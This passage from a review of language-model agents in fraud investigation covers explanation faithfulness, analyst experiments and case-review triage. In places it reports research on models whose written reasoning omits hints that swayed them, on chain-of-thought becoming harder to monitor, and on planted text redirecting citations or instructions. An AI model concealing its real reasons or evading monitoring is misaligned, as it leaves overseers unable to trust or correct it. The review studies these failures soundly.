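Torres and colleagues tested the system mainly on SynthAML, an artificial dataset of more than 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts generated from a statistical model of a real bank's data. They also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among ordinary payments. Where the data had dates, they used the earliest 70% of alerts for training and the latest 20% for testing. The store of past cases held only training cases, so that it could not reveal the answers to test cases.

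| Method | Escalated alerts that were suspicious | Suspicious alerts that it escalated | Sentences whose cited evidence contained the stated facts | Proper response when key evidence was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | 18% | 78% | – | – |
| Decision trees on summary figures | 42% | 66% | – | – |
| Model of the transaction network | 46% | 71% | – | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 54% | 39% |
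| With evidence retrieval | 49% | 73% | 83% | 57% |
| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 88% | 76% |

Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the language model sorted alerts less accurately than ordinary decision trees, and 38% of its citations referred to nothing in the evidence. The counterfactual checks raised accuracy by a few points and the removal test score by considerably more. A person would still have to catch many errors made by the full system. Nearly half of the alerts it escalated were innocent, and about one sentence in eight gave names or figures that were not in the evidence it cited.

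The numbers deserve caution because all the main data was synthetic, no investigator read the rationales, and Torres and colleagues don't name the language models or give margins of error. They refer to a section with the protocol for the counterfactual tests, but the paper doesn't contain one. Part of the gain on the removal test is expected, because the full system screens its output with much the same test. A condition that changes the validator's output may explain the validator better than it explains the language model. The design is more convincing than the measurements, and most of it would be easy to copy.

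### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the output. An explanation can be correct without being faithful. For example, an agent might propose a verdict of fraud because a customer's name looked foreign, then write a sound rationale based on invoices. The investigator could confirm the fraud from the invoices and never learn about the name. For that single case, it is more important that the cited records support the conclusion, but anyone who wants to know how the agent will treat other customers needs the real reasons.

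Researchers have three main ways to test whether a model's verdict relied on the evidence it cited. The most direct is to remove that evidence and run the case again. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They gave models a claim and a set of sentences, asked whether the sentences supported or refuted the claim, then deleted the sentences the model had cited. A model that relied on those sentences should then answer that it lacks the evidence. On claims about Wikipedia articles, four off-the-shelf models kept between 25% and 56% of their original accuracy after the first deletion, so they often gave the same verdict without the evidence they had cited.

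Some of this is harmless, because the remaining sentences may also have supported the claim. After four rounds of deletion, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had lost almost all its accuracy, while the small Llama model kept about a third. The Llama model had probably memorised facts such as where the band Queen formed. No model has memorised a supplier's purchase orders, so the problem should be milder in fraud work. But a model can still have learned a general rule that invoices just under a limit mean fraud, and apply it whatever the file contains.

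When Deng and colleagues trained the Llama model in the ordinary way, on claims with the right answers and evidence, its accuracy rose from 83% to 96%. It kept 89% of that accuracy after they deleted the cited sentences, so it had become far less dependent on the evidence it was given. Training on pairs of examples, with and without the evidence, gave almost the same accuracy and nearly eliminated this problem. A bank or other organisation that trains an agent on its old cases could therefore get more accurate verdicts but citations that are a less reliable guide to what those verdicts depend on, and accuracy figures alone would not reveal this.

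To test whether an agent's verdict depends on the evidence it cites, the tester has to remove everything in the fraud file that shows the same fact. If the agent cites one of four suspicious invoices, deleting that one should not change much, because three remain. If the verdict stays the same after all four are deleted, and nothing else in the file supports it, then it probably didn't depend on the invoices.

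Deletion can also expose evidence that affected a model's output without showing in its written reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed one article at a time from the material given to a small model that predicts news events. In 460 cases, the removal shifted the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. When a misleading article was added instead, the model both adopted and cited the false evidence on 81% of questions. Those citations were faithful, but the forecasts were still wrong. Similarly, an agent investigating fraud can accurately cite a suspect's own letter as the reason for its verdict even when the letter is a bad reason.

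Another test compares the rationale with an attribution, which estimates how each input affected the prediction. For *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models whether each input, such as a company's debts, would push a prediction up, down or neither way. They then computed Shapley values to measure how the inputs affected the models' actual predictions of bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of professional licences. Average agreement ranged from 25 to 57%, where guessing would give 33%. The models judged each input by its name, without seeing a case, so the study tested their descriptions of how they predict in general. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), the same group's study of loan defaults, also collected explanations of individual predictions. It treats a model's account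 of itself as a claim to check, a practice worth adopting.

The comparison takes a lot of computation. AlMarri and colleagues ran the model about 440 times to explain one prediction from 21 inputs. An agent that takes several steps and reads documents would have to repeat the whole investigation for each run. Removing documents one at a time is a rougher test, but it would be practical for an organisation to run on a sample of cases.

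The remaining test, checking that each citation supports its sentence, is the only one an investigator can do at a desk, by opening the source link. It shows whether a citation is correct, but a correct citation may still be unfaithful if the agent reached its view some other way. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) counts a citation as faithful only if the cited document influenced the statement.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) showed that a model's answer and its citation can be only loosely connected. Their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. Planting text this way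 redirected 9 to 15% of citations across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and about 3% on a set drawn from other web pages. The models were small. Three versions that other teams had trained to search and answer correctly did no better, because that training rewarded correct answers but not correct citations.

An explanation can also cite the right record but misstate what it shows. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), language models classified network traffic after researchers had corrupted some of their tools, though one check still gave the right answer. In 307 cases a model nevertheless adopted the false label, and in 88% of those its rationale cited the good check as support for the wrong conclusion. In one rationale, the model stated that the check indicated harmless traffic when it indicated an attack. A verifier that only confirms that the cited item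 exists would pass all of these rationales. A simple fixed rule that used the same number from the check never made this mistake.

### What models disclose about their reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers have tested this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the answer. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, it did so only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

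Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and found admission rates from 40 to 90%. The models were least likely to admit a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. They mentioned hints far more often in the reasoning they wrote first (about 87% by a keyword count) than in the final answer (about 29%). A fraud analyst who sees only the finished rationale may therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning. A "probably fraudulent" note from an earlier investigator could influence an agent much as a hint does. The rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an admission. Three methods applied to the same cases gave rates that differed by 13 percentage points.

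*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, as a faithful explanation should. The study covered 18 models, the newest from late 2025, and used other models as observers. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee will resign. Observers made 11 to 37% fewer mistakes when they saw the explanation. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written for it by a different model, even a stronger one, which suggests that models have some access to how they decide.

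However, between 5 and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. For the leading models, the rate was about 6 to 9%. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, so the principle, though reasonable, was evidently not the basis for its choice.

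Earlier experiments reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggest that written reasoning is most reliable when the model can't do the task without it. A long fraud investigation may be such a task, but a quick verdict on a familiar pattern probably isn't. Long investigations may lose some of this advantage. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that stronger base models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and that some forms of training give models more control over what they write. Its researchers call these imperfect indicators, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve.

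An agent's reasoning is thus useful for finding things to check, but the absence of a bad reason in it proves very little. Gabani includes a test for fabricated or unfaithful rationales among five minimum checks for deploying language models in fraud work, and considers this one of the weakest areas of the published evidence.

### Readable models and explained ones

All of these tests exist because nobody can read the model itself. Some researchers would avoid the problem by using only models simple enough to read, such as a table of points, a short list of rules or a decision tree that fits on a page. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in 2019. She argued that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed that simple models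 are generally less accurate on data with meaningful columns, such as payment records. A readable model also lets an investigator correct a score. If a table gives a customer 20 points for a new address that turns out to be a typing error, the investigator can subtract them.

The counterargument is that complex models catch more fraud and accuse fewer honest people. In the experiment by Torres and colleagues, the threshold rules produced between four and five false alarms for every suspicious alert they escalated. The model of the transaction network produced little more than one, though it found slightly fewer of the suspicious alerts. Making a rule readable does not help the honest customers it wrongly flags.

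But crude thresholds are among the weakest readable models, and the experiment did not include a carefully fitted points table or a small decision tree, so it can't show how much less accurate a well-made readable model would be. Researchers also disagree about what counts as readable. AlMarri and colleagues call their comparison model for loan defaults "transparent and interpretable", although its settings allowed up to 10,000 decision trees.

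An organisation can test whether it needs a complex model by fitting both a simple and a complex one to its own data and comparing their mistakes. If the simple model does nearly as well, there is little reason to use anything else. If the gap is large, the organisation can use the complex model to choose which cases to open, but it must then judge each case on the records alone, without counting the score as evidence.

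This choice is hardly available for an investigation agent as a whole, because a points table can't be used to interpret a supplier's letters. It is available for parts of the work, such as adding up invoices, comparing dates and reading the result of a check, which are suited to ordinary software with fixed rules.

### A verdict that an investigator can check

Take the four invoices from Vasudevan's example again. An agent might return this:

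> Fraud, 93% confidence. The supplier's invoices show a pattern consistent with deliberate splitting to avoid approval.

The investigator can only agree or disagree. The 93% adds less than it seems to. When the model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* stated a confidence of 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and none of the 18 fraud sources that Gabani examined tested whether such figures were accurate. With some invented details about the searches, a better version could read:

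> A rule raised this alert because one supplier sent four invoices just under the $10,000 approval limit within six days. The invoices are for $9,800, $9,750, $9,900 and $9,850 (each amount links to its invoice). All four say "site maintenance" and none names a site. A search for purchase orders under the supplier's name ran correctly and found none, but the agent cannot see orders that staff placed by email. The supplier may have split one job to avoid approval, but this is an inference. Four small jobs in a busy week would produce the same invoices, and nothing found so far rules that out. A single quotation for about $39,000 would point to splitting, while separate orders for four sites would point to ordinary work. The proposed verdict is to escalate the alert and ask the department that ordered the work how many jobs there were.

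The second version is longer and contains no accusation. The investigator can open the four invoices in a couple of minutes and then call the department.

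## What tests show about explanations and agent verdicts

A case file with linked records and clearly labelled inferences gives an investigator something to check. To find out whether this improves investigators' decisions, researchers have to test them on cases with known answers. They have done this several times for explanations of risk scores, but tests of investigation agents usually compare the agent's verdict with the right answer without involving an investigator.

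### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments from an online retailer. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a Portuguese company that sells fraud-detection software. The retailer's model settles the clearest cases automatically and analysts decide the uncertain ones, so the experiment used only uncertain payments. Half of the 1,300 payments were fraudulent, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

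The analysts first judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, such as addresses and payment history. For the next 200 they also saw the model's risk score. For the last 900 they saw the score and an explanation listing the six inputs that contributed most to the score. Three feature attribution methods, SHAP (which uses Shapley values), LIME and TreeInterpreter, each supplied the explanations for 300 of these payments.

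The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone and 51% with the score added. With explanations as well, they were right 57 to 60% of the time. The score cut their time per payment from 60 seconds to 45. With 200 payments per condition, the 62% and 51% figures each have a 90% margin of error of about six percentage points. The drop between them had a p-value of 0.08, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.10 but above the more usual 0.05. The gain from adding explanations to the score was not statistically significant.

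Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to real work. The same three analysts judged new payments from the same retailer, 500 in each of seven conditions. This time 15% were fraudulent, the actual rate among payments that analysts review. The analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their jobs. The researchers assumed that the colleague would decide correctly and added ten minutes to the decision time.

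They also measured mistakes in money. Let *B* be the value of the honest payments that analysts blocked, *M* the value of the frauds they let through, and *H* the value of all the honest payments they reviewed. With the researchers' estimates filled in, the share of revenue lost to mistakes is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{0.8\,B+3\,M}{4\,H}$$

Blocking an honest $100 payment counts as an $80 loss, which combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing later purchases worth $300. Letting through a $100 fraud counts as a $300 loss, because it also brings fees and may attract more fraud. The 4 in the denominator stands for the payment and the later purchases. These weights suit a shop, but an insurer or tax authority would need different ones, since a person who wrongly loses a claim or a refund can't simply go elsewhere.

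| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per payment, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 67 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 66 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 58 | 11.6% |
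| Data, score and random inputs | – | – | 83% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81% | 62 | 9.7% |

In the second experiment, the score made analysts faster (p = 0.0001) and more accurate (p = 0.03). The escalation rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which, at ten minutes per escalation, accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case. The loss hardly changed, because analysts with the score blocked fewer honest customers but missed about as many frauds.

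Explanations did not significantly change accuracy or losses. They slowed the analysts down, significantly so for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Explanations also made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27 to 36% with an explanation. The share of frauds they blocked fell from 49% to around 40% with explanations, but there were only about 75 frauds per condition, so the drop could be due to chance.

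The last two rows of the table are for placebo explanations. One kind listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed meaningless inputs, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts rated the information in the placebos as much worse than in the real explanations, but their decisions were about as good. They saw the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then.

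### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different results to the more realistic design, and the share of payments that are fraudulent does matter. Analysts who expect little fraud approve most payments, so they make many mistakes if half the payments are fraudulent. Accuracy is a poor measure at 15% fraud too, but for a different reason. Approving every payment would be 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts achieved in any condition, but would stop no fraud.

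However, the share of fraud does not fully explain why the score reduced accuracy in the first experiment and improved it in the second. If the first experiment had contained 15% fraud and the analysts had made the same kinds of mistakes, their accuracy would have been 77% with the data alone, which matches the second experiment. With the score, it would have been only 72%, compared with 82% in the second experiment. The remaining difference may be due to chance, since the samples were small, or to practice, since both experiments showed the conditions in a fixed order.

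The two experiments differ less on explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier study, by Jesus and colleagues, found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither experiment provides good evidence that these explanations improve decisions.

After the second experiment, the researchers asked the analysts what would help. The analysts commonly asked for explanations they could easily check against other parts of the data or compare with how their team usually decides. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments. One analyst had stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another had double-checked each one, which took time. An explanation such as "New payee, 0.25" gives an analyst little to check. A link to the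 list of earlier payees would let the analyst see in seconds whether the payee is new.

### Larger studies, and explanations in words

The largest study of this kind, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) It compared giving people no explanation with giving them one from each of eight versions of Shapley attribution, which differ mainly in how they fill in a missing input. None of the eight made people more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident.

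The researchers also computed common measures of explanation quality, including faithfulness, but these did not predict which explanations people would find clear or useful. A faithful attribution still helps the engineers who maintain the model, but an organisation can't assume it will help the analysts. Four of the five datasets concerned subjects other than fraud, such as credit and maternal health. Feedzai staff took part in all three studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

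An agent's rationale is a written argument, which may persuade people in ways a bar chart does not. The available evidence comes from outside fraud work. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model changed how often people followed an AI's predictions, but not how often they decided correctly. People relied more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones, and this difference was clearest when they saw no explanation.

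*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its judgement together with evidence and reasoning had less than half the odds of answering correctly that they had without help. The drop was smaller and not statistically significant when they saw only the wrong judgement, or help that contained no judgement. A good case file also contains evidence and reasoning, so a thorough file may make a wrong verdict harder to reject. Some ways of presenting the file may reduce this effect, but a longer rationale alone does not protect against it.

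### An agent compared with a plain score

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested how good an agent's verdicts are by comparing them with the simplest alternative, calling a payment fraudulent whenever the classifier's score is at least 0.5.

The payments came from PaySim, a synthetic dataset of about 6.4 million mobile-money transactions, of which 8,213 are fraudulent. A flaw in the data made fraud far too easy to detect. The change in the sender's balance matched the amount sent almost exactly in more than 99% of frauds but in only 21% of honest transactions. When Sharma removed the sender's balances, the classifier's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks frauds above honest payments, fell from 0.998 to 0.768.

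The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta released in late 2024. It had four tools for gathering evidence:

- the details of the transaction
- the classifier's score, with the five inputs that contributed most to it
- the links between the accounts involved and other accounts
- the distances to the most similar known frauds and the most similar known honest payments

Sharma gave the agent 60 cases with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of which were frauds. For each case, the agent had to choose between fraud, not fraud and escalate, and write a rationale.

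The agent was right in 39 of 60 cases (65.0%), and the plain threshold was right in 43 (71.7%). They disagreed on eight cases. The agent corrected a mistake by the classifier in two of these and replaced a correct decision with a wrong one in the other six. It gave a coherent rationale each time. It never chose to escalate, although the classifier's output was uncertain in every case.

Eight disagreements are too few to show that the agent is worse than the threshold. If the agent's changes were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. But the experiment also gives no reason to think the agent is better. Sharma points out that every tool drew on the same classifier and inputs, so the agent had no independent evidence. A real investigation agent might do better because it can read a letter or find a purchase order that the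 classifier never sees.

The comparison also depends on the equal mix of frauds and honest payments. In all eight disagreements, the classifier's score indicated fraud and the agent answered "not fraud", so the agent cleared six frauds and two honest payments. But among the more than 100,000 test transactions that a simpler version of the classifier scored between 0.2 and 0.8, fewer than 0.2% were fraudulent. With so few frauds, an agent that leans towards "not fraud" would probably be more accurate than the threshold, while still missing frauds that the threshold would catch. As with the human analysts, which is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, not only on accuracy.

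### How the agent cleared a fraud

One of the six frauds, case_3929213, was a withdrawal of 411,566.70, larger than about 94% of withdrawals in the data. The money went to an account with an opening balance of zero that had received transfers from nine senders. The classifier gave it a score of 0.677. The opening balance and a measure of how unusual the transaction was compared with honest ones contributed most to the score, and both pointed towards fraud.

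The agent consulted all four tools, in the same order as every other case. Its rationale called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders "could suggest a suspicious pattern". It then concluded that the withdrawal was not fraud, because the most similar honest payment was closer to it (a distance of 0.014) than the most similar fraud (0.072).

In all eight disagreements, the agent's rationale cited the shorter distance to an honest example. That is weak evidence. If there are more honest examples than frauds, the nearest honest example will tend to be closer for that reason alone, and a fraudster who imitates ordinary payments will produce a close honest match on purpose. The agent was instructed to treat the score as the strongest single signal, and it repeated this in the rationale while deciding against the score.

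The rationale contains no invented facts, so a reviewer who checked the score, the nine senders and both distances would find them all correct. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to ask whether a similar honest payment is a good reason to dismiss the other evidence.

### A rule for escalating disagreements

Because the agent never escalated any cases, Sharma designed a rule to escalate them. The rule sends a case to a person if the agent disagrees with the classifier and the score is either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. It would also send any case the agent chose to escalate. Otherwise, the agent's verdict stands.

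The rule escalates two of the 60 cases, including case_3929213. The agent's verdict was wrong in both. Of the remaining 58 verdicts, 39 are correct (67.2%).

This doesn't validate the rule, because Sharma wrote it after seeing these mistakes and tested it on the same cases, as the study acknowledges. A rule fitted to known mistakes will usually catch some of them. Sharma's rule needs a test on new cases, preferably with a realistic share of fraud.

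The rule achieves little even on its own cases. If a person decided both escalated cases correctly, the total would rise to 41 correct decisions, fewer than the 43 from the plain threshold. The other four harmful disagreements had scores between 0.5 and 0.65, so the agent's verdict stood. Escalating all eight disagreements would have caught all six harmful ones. But the agent and the classifier were both wrong in 15 other cases, which no rule based on disagreement can find.

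### Newer models

Llama 3.3 70B is an old model, and it may be an unusually poor choice for this work. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested ten models on synthetic company records in which two employees posed a threat. At the first sorting stage, Llama 3.3 70B had a false-positive rate of 81%, while eight of the other nine models had rates of 2.3% or less.

All ten models identified both guilty employees, but eight also accused a third, who was the victim of a phone scam. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 made no mistakes in their verdicts. A victim's account often shows the same activity as a culprit's, and mistaking one for the other would be serious in fraud work. With only two culprits in the test, the perfect scores do not prove much.

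In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) tested whether more recent models can leave a case open, a skill that Sharma's agent lacked. They built case files from official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects, and from server failures. The model requests records over several turns, then either closes the case with a conclusion or leaves it open and names what is missing. In 41 of the 64 main test cases, the official investigators could not determine the cause.

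Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the cases but closed 17 of the 41 that should have stayed open. In one of those 17, a small plane had failed to climb and hit trees, and the official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini wrote that nobody could determine the precise mechanical reason but still closed the case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did better, leaving about 35 of the 41 open.

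A language model acting as judge marked 91% of Gemini's answers as presenting something as established when the evidence only suggested it. A different judge model marked 55%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but even the lower figure is high. In a fraud file, the same error would change "the supplier may have split one job" to "the supplier split one job".

Bi and colleagues also removed the records that supported a conclusion and checked whether the model still closed the case. Gemini closed 93% of these cases. GPT-6 Sol closed 35%, compared with 83% when the researchers removed the same number of other records. The test used only 23 cases, and it favours GPT-6 Sol because the researchers removed the records it had cited. Even so, the results suggest that current models differ greatly in how much their conclusions depend on the evidence.

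Training can make a model less likely to overstate the evidence. Bi and colleagues trained a small model on example investigations, including some that left the case open, and the share of its answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97% to 35%. When they removed the open cases from the training examples, the model never left a case open. An organisation that trains an agent only on old cases with a clear verdict could also end up with an agent that never leaves a case open.

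### Reviewable and correct

A decision is reviewable if someone can reconstruct which evidence, model outputs and rules led to it, and correct if it matches what actually happened. The decision in Case_3929213 was wrong even though it was fully reviewable. A score on its own can be correct while giving a reviewer almost nothing to examine. Sharma recommends that organisations test reviewability and correctness separately.

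People easily confuse whether a verdict is correct with whether its explanation is faithful to the sources, partly because they use the word "accuracy" for both. The finance professionals interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* judged the accuracy of traditional models by their false positives and false negatives. For generative systems, such as assistants that search documents, they meant faithfulness to the source documents. The rationale in case_3929213 was accurate in that second sense. An agent that proposes verdicts has to meet both standards. For this reason, *FraudSMSWalker* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise fraudulent text messages and the web pages they link to, scores the label and its supporting evidence separately.

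Reviewability is still worth having. Sharma discovered the agent's reliance on distances by reading the stored transcripts, and a developer could now remove the distance tool or change the instructions. Nobody could have found the cause from the verdicts alone. But Sharma already knew which verdicts were wrong, while an investigator with a queue of cases has to notice the weak argument in a file that looks sound.

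Sharma's experiment showed that an agent can give a coherent rationale for a wrong verdict. Sharma also writes that the coherent rationales created misplaced confidence, but the experiment could not show this because no analyst read them. Sharma acknowledges that only a test with analysts could establish whether the transcripts improve reviews.

### What nobody has measured

That gap is typical of the field. Gabani reviewed 49 sources on the use of language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related work, as of May 2026. None of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation reported the dollar cost per decision, clean timings or any test of calibration (the accuracy of stated confidence). Four of the 14 sources on content moderation had some evidence on speed, cost or efficiency.

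Gabani counts three of the 18 fraud sources as having human or user-facing evidence. One, the evaluation of the FAA Framework, used a language model as the rater. Another tested warnings about phishing emails on 750 people, who were not investigating cases. Only the third, a study of telecom fraud, included a comparison involving reviewers.

Gabani proposes that anyone deploying such a system should at least be able to answer five questions:

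1. How fast must the system respond, and what share of cases will it handle?
2. What does each decision cost, and is the benefit worth it?
3. Which outputs trigger an automatic action, which go to a person, and which lead to nothing?
4. Does the evidence support the rationales, and can tests detect fabricated or unfaithful ones?
5. How does the system behave when someone plants misleading text in the records it reads?

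Gabani cites a public competition in which all 13 leading models tested were vulnerable to planted instructions. Between 0.5 and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, but a fraudster who can submit many documents can try many times.

The survey is limited because one person chose and classified the sources, and searched more specifically for deployment evidence in moderation than in fraud. Companies may also have measurements that they don't publish, since details could help fraudsters, but outsiders can't use those to judge whether a system works.

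The five questions also leave out the effect on people, which Gabani says organisations should report separately. The survey proposes a controlled study of whether AI-written case summaries improve reviewers' accuracy and speed, and whether reviewers rely on them too much. Such a study should give one group of investigators the original records, another the agent's file without a verdict, and a third the file with a verdict. Some verdicts would have to be wrong but have rationales as coherent as the one in case_3929213, so that researchers could count how many of the wrong verdicts investigators reject.

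## Deciding which cases a person must examine

Suppose that ten investigators each have 30 hours a week to review case files, or 300 hours in all, and that agents deliver 60 files a week. If each file cites 200 documents, and it takes three minutes to open a document and compare it with the sentence that cites it, checking a whole file takes ten hours. The team could check 30 files completely and ignore the rest, or check half the documents in every file. If they pick that half at random, they will miss a single misread document half the time, even if the verdict depends on it. Hiring ten more people would let the team check all 60 files completely, but if the agents then delivered 120 files a week, the team would again have time to check only half the documents.

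Someone therefore has to decide which cases go unchecked. This decision is often a threshold in the software, but it is part of the oversight because it determines which mistakes people could find. Published experience is limited. Gabani classified 32 papers on language models in fraud detection and content moderation, and only three describe a system that handles routine cases quickly and passes on selected ones. Of those three, only one passes them to a person.

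### Rules for choosing cases

| Rule | What people review | Mistakes they will not see |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions | Every proposal to block, refuse or report | Frauds that the agent clears |
| Score band | Cases with middling scores | Confident mistakes at either end |
| Disagreement | Cases where the agent and the classifier differ | Cases where both are wrong |
| Stakes | Large sums or serious consequences | Small frauds repeated many times |

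Organisations can combine these rules. If 10 of the 60 weekly files propose a verdict of fraud, checking those ten completely takes 100 hours and leaves four hours for each of the other 50. Reviewers can therefore check every accusation in full as long as accusations are a small part of the work.

Disagreement between the agent and the classifier is a useful signal mainly when the agent has read something the classifier has not, such as a customer's letter. Sharma's escalation rule lacked this advantage because both used the same data.

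Stakes need a separate rule because a system with a low error rate can still lose a lot of money. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated a system that approves low-scoring payments, blocks high-scoring ones and sends the rest to analysts. In two days of European card payments, fraud's share of the money approved automatically was about three times its share of the number of payments approved. In a set of cryptocurrency transactions, its share of the money was far smaller than its share of the number. The amount of money also measures the stakes only for the organisation. A $300 benefit payment is a trivial sum to an agency, but the person waiting for it may need it to pay the rent.

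### What a review is worth

For a case that the system is about to close, a review pays for itself if

$$p\times L\times r>c$$

where *p* is the chance that the case is a fraud, *L* is the loss if it goes through, *r* is the share of such errors that a reviewer catches, and *c* is the cost of the review. With *p* = 0.02 and *L* = $5,000, the expected loss is $100. If a review costs $60, it pays only if *r* is above 0.6.

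Few organisations know their *r*, which they can measure only by giving reviewers cases with known answers. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that analysts refuse 85% of fraudulent payments when a thief has taken over the account, but only 55% when a scammer has persuaded the victim to pay. With those values, a $60 review would be worth its cost for suspected takeovers but not for suspected scams. The values are assumed rather than measured, so they show only how much the decision to review depends on *r*.

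The rule also leaves out the cost of wrongly accusing someone. A reviewer who opens a case that was about to close may decide, mistakenly, that an honest customer is a fraudster. If *f* is the share of honest cases in which this happens and *A* is the cost of a wrong accusation, the condition becomes

$$p\,L\,r-(1-p)\,f\,A>c$$

*PixSim* assumes that *f* is 0.03. If a wrong accusation costs $1,000, the new term is about $29, and the reviewer has to catch 89% of frauds for the review to break even. If a wrong accusation costs $5,000, the term is $147, which is more than the whole expected loss from fraud. Reviewing such cases would do more harm than good even if the reviewer caught every fraud.

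Reviewing an agent's proposed accusation can prevent a wrong one. If there is a 10% chance that the person is innocent, a wrong accusation costs $5,000, and the reviewer corrects 60% of wrong accusations, the review prevents $300 of expected harm, minus the cost of any real frauds the reviewer mistakenly clears.

Organisations weigh wrong accusations against missed frauds, even if nobody writes the weighting down. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) calculated the weighting implied by a common target in fraud detection, which is to catch as many frauds as possible while rejecting at most 5% of honest applicants. On their data, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant counted 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudulent one. This weighting, which the applicants had no part in setting, treats one missed fraud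 as equal to turning away 17 or 18 honest people.

Published cost formulas differ in how they treat reviewers' mistakes. Deng's formula includes the frauds that reviewers miss but assumes they never block an honest customer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) allows for both kinds of mistake.

The burden of a review also depends on how busy the reviewers are, because each added case delays those behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that sends a case to an expert only if the expected harm from the model's error exceeds the combined burden of the review and the extra delay. This uses the experts' time efficiently, but two customers with identical records could be treated differently because one case arrived when the queue was long. The rule also assumes that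 experts are always right, and the experiments used mathematics and medical questions instead of fraud cases.

### Learning who should decide

A middling score shows that the model is unsure, but an analyst may be no better at that kind of case. Learning-to-defer methods therefore estimate how likely each is to be right. One model predicts whether the case is fraud, and a second, trained on analysts' past decisions, predicts how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. The system gives the case to the first model or to an analyst, whichever is most likely to be right. If there is enough training data and the estimates converge to the true probabilities, no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average.

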